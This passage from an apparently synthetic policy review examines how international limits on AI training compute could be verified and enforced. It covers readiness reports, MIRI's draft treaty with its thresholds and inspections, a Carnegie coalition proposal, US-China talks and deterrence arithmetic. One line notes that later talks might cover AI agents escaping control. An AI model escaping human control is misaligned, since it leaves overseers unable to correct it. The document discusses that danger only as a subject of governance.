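Three reports from late 2024 and 2025 and Ansari's 2026 review assess how ready these methods are:

| Source | Ready or nearly ready | Still to build | Timescale |
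|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Inspectors reading code, limits on links, recorded power patterns | Re-running in a trusted data centre, FlexHEGs | Under 2 years for the nearly ready methods; 1–5 for re-running, 2–5 for FlexHEGs |
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programmes, interviews, intelligence work | Secure chip features, network devices, power sensors | Depends on research progress |
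| Harack and colleagues | Agreements to pool resources, but not rules on data-centre computing | Verification hardware, a jointly verified data centre | A few years of serious effort |
| Ansari | Physical inspection, power monitoring, cloud companies' records | Counting operations on the chip, proof of training, FlexHEGs | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 years to spread |

The estimates differ partly because Scher and Thiergart allow inspectors' access to substitute for technology. An inspector who can read all the code doesn't need a FlexHEG, but few governments would grant that access. Harack and colleagues assume a much less cooperative world, in which developers can split training among small sites with little loss and the agreement covers secret military work. They still expect rules on data-centre computing to be verifiable after five years of serious effort.

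Baker and colleagues are more guarded. They describe six largely independent layers of verification: chip features, network devices, power sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. In principle, each could expose a violation if the others failed. But Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the first three layers, which are technical, until research has made substantial progress. The other three need little preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

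The reports broadly agree that verification is possible, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because some of them share contributors and much of the evidence is expert judgement about devices that nobody has built. Aaron Scher also contributed to the Oxford report, as did Miles Brundage, one of Baker's co-authors.

Ansari finds that the methods a treaty needs most are generally the least mature. On his timescale, counted from April 2026, secure chips would become widespread enough between late 2031 and 2034. The four years allowed for them to spread may be too pessimistic, since new chips quickly come to dominate the world's stock, but the older chips would still be enough for very large forbidden runs.

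The 2026 experiments have made power measurement more credible, but they haven't shown that any method works across a whole data centre whose owner is trying to defeat it.

### Secrets and untrusted hardware

Developers have good reason to fear for their trade secrets, because a model's weights are small enough to copy and may have cost billions of dollars to produce. The jointly verified data centre limits this risk by releasing only short results. Power sensors need more care, because researchers have used similar measurements to recover details of a model's design and even its weights. Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge this risk, but they found that sampling 256 times less often barely affected accuracy, so inspectors could record much less. Nobody has shown how much these slower recordings would still reveal.

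Military users have a stronger objection, since even the level of activity at a site could reveal preparations for an operation. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. Scher and Thiergart suggest inspectors who live at the site and have limited contact with home. Limits on links between chips may be easier to accept, because inspectors wouldn't examine what the chips are computing. Exempting military sites altogether would give a government an obvious place to train a forbidden model. Harack and colleagues concede that detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify even after five years of work.

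As with location checks, neither the United States nor China could easily trust features built into the other's chips. The usual proposal is to use separate sensors with a simple, published design, some of which each side could take apart at random to look for hidden functions. Ansari argues that such hardware need not be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, as it does with the IAEA's seals. Altering thousands of chips one by one would be impractical even for a state, but a hidden weakness added at the factory could affect all of them, and checking a finished AI chip against its design is still a research problem.

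The reply is therefore more convincing for sensors than for AI chips. Replacing insecure chips would also be very expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million new H100s would cost $120 billion, and the world had about five times that many AI chips at the end of 2025.

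## What an agreement between rival states would require

Sensors and inspectors are useful to rival states only under an agreement that settles what the inspectors may see, who employs them and what happens if they find a violation. The most detailed public draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group. MIRI thinks superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably wipe out humanity, so the treaty would stop progress towards it until researchers know how to make it safe, which might take decades. Some of its provisions are therefore stricter than an agreement with a narrower aim would need.

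### The MIRI draft

The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every state. They would be the first members of its Executive Council, and every positive decision would need the consent of both. A technical body under a director-general would keep the register of chips, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the thresholds. In an emergency, the director-general could change a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. This would only partly solve the problem of outdated thresholds, because the coalition could respond quickly to a new training method but would need both countries' consent to keep the change beyond 30 days.

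The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations. For a run between 10^22 and that limit, the developer must submit its code and data for review and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10^22 need no permission. A separate limit of 10^23 applies to further training of models that existed before the treaty. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. People could keep using these models but couldn't improve them much.

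Any group of connected or co-located chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, or as much memory, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would have to update the register every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips, though some with small clusters might have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely.

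Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 H100s to fit the training thresholds. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. However, the limit would affect more owners as chips get faster. A standard server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips has a TPP of 288,000, above the draft's limit of about 253,000, so a university department with one such server would have to declare it.

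The treaty would also restrict research, because better training methods would otherwise make its thresholds obsolete. The draft bans or controls work on more efficient training, faster AI chips and better ways to manufacture them. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them.

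Members of the agreement would not sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to states outside it. If those states tried to build superintelligence anyway, they could face sanctions, sabotage and finally military attack. The reason for this pressure is how soon others might catch up if fewer states halted. Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States halted alone, and that somebody else would do so in perhaps a couple of years if China halted too.

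Taiwan needs a special arrangement because it makes most AI chips and China wouldn't accept it as a state party. The draft bases this arrangement on how the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites. Taiwan isn't a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the inspections take place under an agreement that includes the United States.

### How the thresholds compare

MIRI's ban would start well below the thresholds in existing laws and in some other proposals. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies above 10^26. Neither law forbids models above its threshold. The physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes a ban above 10^27.

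| Law or proposal | Training threshold (operations) | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^22 | Inspectors must approve the run |
| MIRI draft | 10^24 | Ban |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Duties to assess and reduce risks |
| California's 2025 law | 10^26 | Duties to publish safety plans and report incidents |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | Ban |

The thousandfold gap between the two bans' thresholds reflects a disagreement about how dangerous today's models are, but it also determines how small a hidden site inspectors must be able to find. Reaching 10^27 operations in a year takes about 79,000 H100s, and reaching 10^24 takes about 79. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 H100s to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and say those below 100 may be quite difficult.

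They accept this because nobody can predict the scale at which training becomes dangerous, and they consider a threshold that is too high far worse than one that is too low. That is consistent with their view of the risk. But at this scale the treaty would depend less on foreign surveillance than on sales records, local police and informers, which work reasonably well against a private company but badly against a government hiding its own chips.

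Scher and colleagues also mention a staged version, in which states would declare clusters above 100,000 H100s within ten days and those above 10,000 within the next 30. A staged agreement would match what inspectors can check at each point, much as the 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests, which were hard to detect. But it would give a cheating state more time to break up a large cluster and hide the pieces.

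### Who would do the inspecting

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would each run its own verification effort, using its own intelligence services. The technical body would share everything it learned with both. Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala University instead propose a permanent international inspectorate. They base the proposal on a database of 99 verification arrangements in 33 arms-control treaties. Institutional inspectors appear in 47 per cent of the arrangements with many parties but are rare in those with two. Hundreds of pairs of states can't easily organise visits to each other. An accused government also finds it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as hostile propaganda.

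The Uppsala inspectorate would be organised like the OPCW, the chemical weapons body, and would borrow its methods from the body that monitors nuclear tests, which has 337 monitoring facilities worldwide. Its network would collect electricity data, chip export records, cloud usage patterns, and readings that operators volunteer. Inspectors would visit a site if the data showed an anomaly there.

One weakness of the test-ban model is that it has produced monitoring without inspections. States signed the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it. Its monitoring network already operates and has detected North Korea's nuclear tests, but states can't use the treaty's right to inspect a suspicious site until the treaty takes effect. An AI monitoring network might also be built long before the great powers agreed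 to on-site inspections.

The two designs differ most over surprise inspections. The MIRI draft requires a state to open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council must first approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its executive council vote to stop it. The automatic triggers that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose would avoid a vote, but the parties would still have to agree on what counts as unusual computing activity. They would probably argue about that for years, because a sensitive trigger would send inspectors to many honest operators.

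### How many inspectors

A rough estimate shows how the staff depends on the size of the sites. Suppose that the agreement covers 1,000 sites and that three inspectors visit each one four times a year for three days:

*1,000 sites × 4 visits × 3 inspectors × 3 days = 36,000 inspector-days a year*

If each inspector spends 100 days a year in the field, the agency needs 360 inspectors, slightly more than the IAEA has. The IAEA's inspectors average only about 50 days, and at that rate the agency would need 720.

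An agreement with a limit as low as 16 H100-equivalents would cover far more sites. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 0.1 megawatts, about enough for 100 H100s. Many contain no AI chips, but the draft would also cover clusters less than a fifth of that size, so 30,000 sites is reasonable for a rough calculation. The table keeps the assumption of 100 field days.

| Sites and visits | Inspector-days a year | Inspectors |
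|---|---|---|
| 1,000 sites, four visits a year | 36,000 | 360 |
| 10,000 sites, four visits a year | 360,000 | 3,600 |
| 30,000 sites, four visits a year | 1,080,000 | 10,800 |
| 1,000 large sites as above, plus 30,000 small ones that two inspectors visit for one day a year | 96,000 | 960 |

The last row suggests that low thresholds needn't require a huge inspectorate, as long as a short annual visit is enough at a small site. An annual visit may not be enough, because a cluster of 100 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 operations between visits, in a little over nine months.

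Stationing inspectors permanently at data centres would take many more people. The American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant, and doing the same at 1,000 data centres would take 2,000 people. Keeping one American and one Chinese inspector on duty around the clock at each would take roughly 10,000, since each post would need about five full-time employees.

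Paying inspectors would be easier than recruiting them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI developer may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. Even at $500,000 each, 10,800 inspectors would cost $5.4 billion a year. That is less than 1 per cent of the $670 billion that the biggest American technology companies will spend on computing clusters in 2026, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Finding thousands of people with the right skills would be harder, because the companies they inspect would want to hire them. The OPCW already loses expertise through a rule that limits most careers there to seven years. But only some of the inspectors would need to be AI specialists, because counting chips takes much less training than judging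 whether a log of calculations is genuine.

### Why a state would join or refuse

Fear of a rival's lead can push a government toward an agreement or away from one. A state that expects to lose the race should welcome a halt, but the leader would have to give up its advantage. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would sacrifice the American lead in AI. China would also give something up, because the ban on chipmaking research would stop it from catching up with TSMC. Sales of chipmaking machines would need the Council's consent, so Washington could keep blocking the sale of EUV machines to China. Chinese officials could reasonably object that the treaty would make their dependence permanent, much as the Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan.

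Secrecy is a greater problem for countries outside the Council. A French developer that wanted to train a medium-sized model would have to show its code and data to officials from the two countries whose companies it competes with. The draft forbids inspectors from taking data away, but they could still remember useful ideas. The draft allows more automated monitoring and less access for foreigners at military sites.

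The draft would also require most states to give up a good deal of sovereignty. The Executive Council could amend the treaty by itself, and other members could only make recommendations. A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and first surrender or disable its covered chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice and lets the departing state keep its reactors, which helped North Korea. The draft's stricter rule would make withdrawal less dangerous for other states, but governments might hesitate to join knowing what they would have to give up to leave.

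States also want the economic growth they expect from AI. India offers data-centre operators a 20-year tax holiday, and France has announced €109 billion in AI investment commitments. Under the MIRI draft, data centres could keep running existing models, so these investments wouldn't become worthless. But much of the spending assumes better models, which the treaty is meant to prevent.

#### The objection from concentrated power

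Critics of such schemes worry about how the controlling body might use its authority. Under the MIRI draft, two governments would decide who may own AI chips, what researchers may study and which countries could face attack. They could dismiss the director-general at will, and no court could overrule them. The Council could also limit the world's annual production of AI chips.

Scher and colleagues agree that governments could abuse parts of the scheme, but argue that the alternative is worse, because a private company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology ever made. They also suggest safeguards, such as narrow legal powers and joint control by several states.

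This reply is persuasive only to someone who thinks superintelligence is near. If it is decades away, the treaty would create a powerful surveillance system without preventing anything in the meantime. Joint control also offers limited protection, because Washington and Beijing would watch each other closely but would share an interest in keeping other countries from competing with them. A council with more members, or a court that heard complaints from researchers and smaller states, would reduce this danger but slow decisions.

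### Where governments and companies stand

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist, and President Trump's recent statements support this. Before his September 2026 summit with Xi Jinping, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China took the same view. A few weeks earlier, he had asked American companies not to slow down, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. He was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

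Xi sounded more cautious. He said AI must always remain under human control, which commits China to very little. China also wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. A two-country council would fit poorly with that aim, although it would give China a veto and equal standing with the United States. Neither government has publicly offered to let the other inspect its data centres.

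AI companies have reasons both to support and to oppose an agreement. Scher and colleagues quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. They also report that Elon Musk joined the AI race because he believed it would go ahead without him. A developer who reasons like this might support a limit that binds every competitor. But a ban on training above 10^24 operations would stop all the leading companies from training successors to the models they sell now, so general statements of concern are weak evidence that they would accept it. Chipmakers have less reason to agree, since the draft would let the Council limit their output and stop them from designing faster chips.

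States that host data centres have more to gain from the present competition. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a host can tax the operators, regulate them and require local partners. They think even a single-digit share of the world's AI compute could give a country real influence if it could credibly threaten to switch that compute off. A treaty that put every transfer of chips under a central body would weaken that threat. But a small country that rents its AI from abroad can lose access whenever the supplier's government changes its mind, so guaranteed access under supervision might suit it better.

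### The case for a coalition of suppliers

Phillips-Robins and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, argue for a coalition of democracies instead of a halt. Their financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre suggests that speed matters most to companies choosing a site. A year's delay costs an American project about $550 million, more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. Typical projects take about 24 months in the United States and 42 in Germany. They therefore urge democracies to speed up permits and grid connections.

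The coalition would be a loose network without a formal institution. Its members would ease investment in each other's data centres, cooperate on critical minerals and safety research, and possibly give each other preferential access to chips. The abandoned Biden rule is one model for this, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues think a system negotiated with allies would last longer than one Washington imposed. The United States would gain partners with spare power and land. A group that included its main allies and India would generate more electricity than China, which now produces nearly two and a half times as much as the United States.

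The safety argument for a democratic lead in AI is that a close race tempts developers to cut corners on safety, while a comfortable lead lets democracies take more care. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that authoritarian governments are more likely to hide accidents, as the Soviet Union did with Chernobyl. They reject a moratorium on data centres because it would give up the benefits of AI and cede its development to China.

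This plan has big practical advantages over a mutual limit. It doesn't need China's consent or foreign inspectors in server rooms, and its members could start with measures that help their own economies. But it contains nothing that would make the leaders slow down. A government could use its lead to run safety tests or to build a more powerful model. The paper says its goal is to shift relative progress, not to speed up construction overall, yet most of its domestic proposals would speed up construction.

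Which plan looks better depends largely on which danger a government fears more. The coalition directly addresses the danger that China will dominate AI, whereas MIRI's treaty would give up an advantage. But if the main danger is a system that nobody can control, the coalition only makes it more likely that a democracy will be the one to build it.

The two plans also affect each other. A coalition that controls the supply of chips could offer China access to them in exchange for inspections, and the MIRI draft uses the same incentive to attract other states. The offer loses value as Huawei makes more of its own. If both sides expect talks, each also has a reason to buy or hide as many chips as it can beforehand.

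### What the US-China dialogue has produced

The only official talks between the two main powers are much more modest than any of these plans. At the end of the September summit in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, and China's foreign ministry confirmed both points. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the ministry said it respected the American term "super intelligence", but it still uses "artificial intelligence".

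On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare how they test advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Later talks might cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements a week after his speech still didn't explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

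Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement goes further than a November 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is still a principle with no means of verification, and the public account comes only from the US side.

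None of these announcements limits the number or location of AI chips, but the talks could make it easier to reach an agreement that does. Officials who compare testing methods have to explain what they consider dangerous, and an incident channel would let one government ask about a suspicious training run before accusing the other in public. American and Soviet leaders set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before their first treaty limiting strategic weapons.

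### Responding to a violation

The MIRI draft sets a fast timetable for disputes. A state that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days. The complaining state can then go to the Executive Council, which may order an inspection with 24 hours' notice. Even if the Council decided instantly, the process could take six days. In that time, about 4,800 hidden H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed could complete a run of 10^24 operations. Inspectors could therefore establish that a large site had broken the rule, but often too late to stop the run.

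The Council would also judge whether a violation had occurred. It could require closer monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force. These penalties could work against a small country that depends on imported chips. They would fail against the United States or China, because either could veto a finding that it had broken the agreement. No state can veto a finding by the IAEA's board, but either country can veto enforcement in the Security Council.

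#### Penalties that could deter a great power

How severe a penalty has to be depends on how likely inspectors are to discover the violation. Let *p* be the chance of discovery, *G* the gain from cheating undetected and *L* the loss if caught. Cheating pays if:

*(1 − p) × G > p × L*

Intelligence services have about a 16 per cent chance of finding the hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s before it finishes a run of 10^27 operations. To deter a government that cares only about expected value, the loss from being caught would have to be more than five times the gain from finishing. If the project needed ten years, the chance of discovery would be 89 per cent, and a loss of one eighth of the gain would be enough. Better detection can therefore make up for weak penalties, which matters because strong ones are hard to impose on a great power.

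Trade sanctions would hurt both sides, since China could respond by restricting rare earth exports. Stopping chip deliveries is more credible because the supplying states can do it by themselves, but it wouldn't affect the chips already in use. China also couldn't do the same to the United States, because American companies don't depend on Chinese chips.

The most credible threat against cheating is probably that the other side will stop complying too. The United States withdrew from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, saying that Russia had broken it, and Russia later dropped its own restraint. States can respond this way without a council or court, but the threat deters a state only if it prefers the agreement to an open race, and a government that decides to cheat may no longer do so. In MIRI's view of the danger, carrying out the threat would also bring on the disaster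 the treaty was meant to prevent.

Scher and colleagues mention some ways to make the penalty harder to escape. Each power could install switches that permanently disable the other's clusters, or chips could need regular licences from several governments. The parties could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if a party withdrew. These arrangements would make cheating riskier, but a government would have to trust its rival not to use the switch in an unrelated quarrel, such as one over Taiwan.

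#### The danger of escalation

The draft allows "Protective Actions" as a last resort, ranging from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. A single member could act on credible evidence without the Council's prior approval. It would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat had ended, and the Council would review the action afterwards. The other members would promise not to treat a limited strike as aggression. Scher and colleagues argue that stating this openly makes the deterrent clearer and helps to prevent abuse.

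Their precedents include the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's centrifuges, the bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, whereas China and the United States do. A Chinese or American government whose data centres were under attack might not believe the strike was limited, whatever it had signed, and would have to decide quickly how to respond. Iran has already struck data centres, hitting two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and damaging another in Bahrain in March 2026, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues note.

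A state could also act against another by mistake. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because they believed it had weapons of mass destruction, and inspectors later found no stockpiles. The signs of a forbidden training run are more ambiguous than those of a chemical weapons plant, since the same building could be used to run a permitted model. A rule that allows one state to act on its own evidence therefore needs a high standard of proof, but waiting for proof could give a violator time to finish the training run.

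An attack could also destroy the means of checking what remained, as the bombing of Iran did. Chips are easier to move than a uranium enrichment plant, so a state that expected an attack could spread them among ordinary buildings beforehand.
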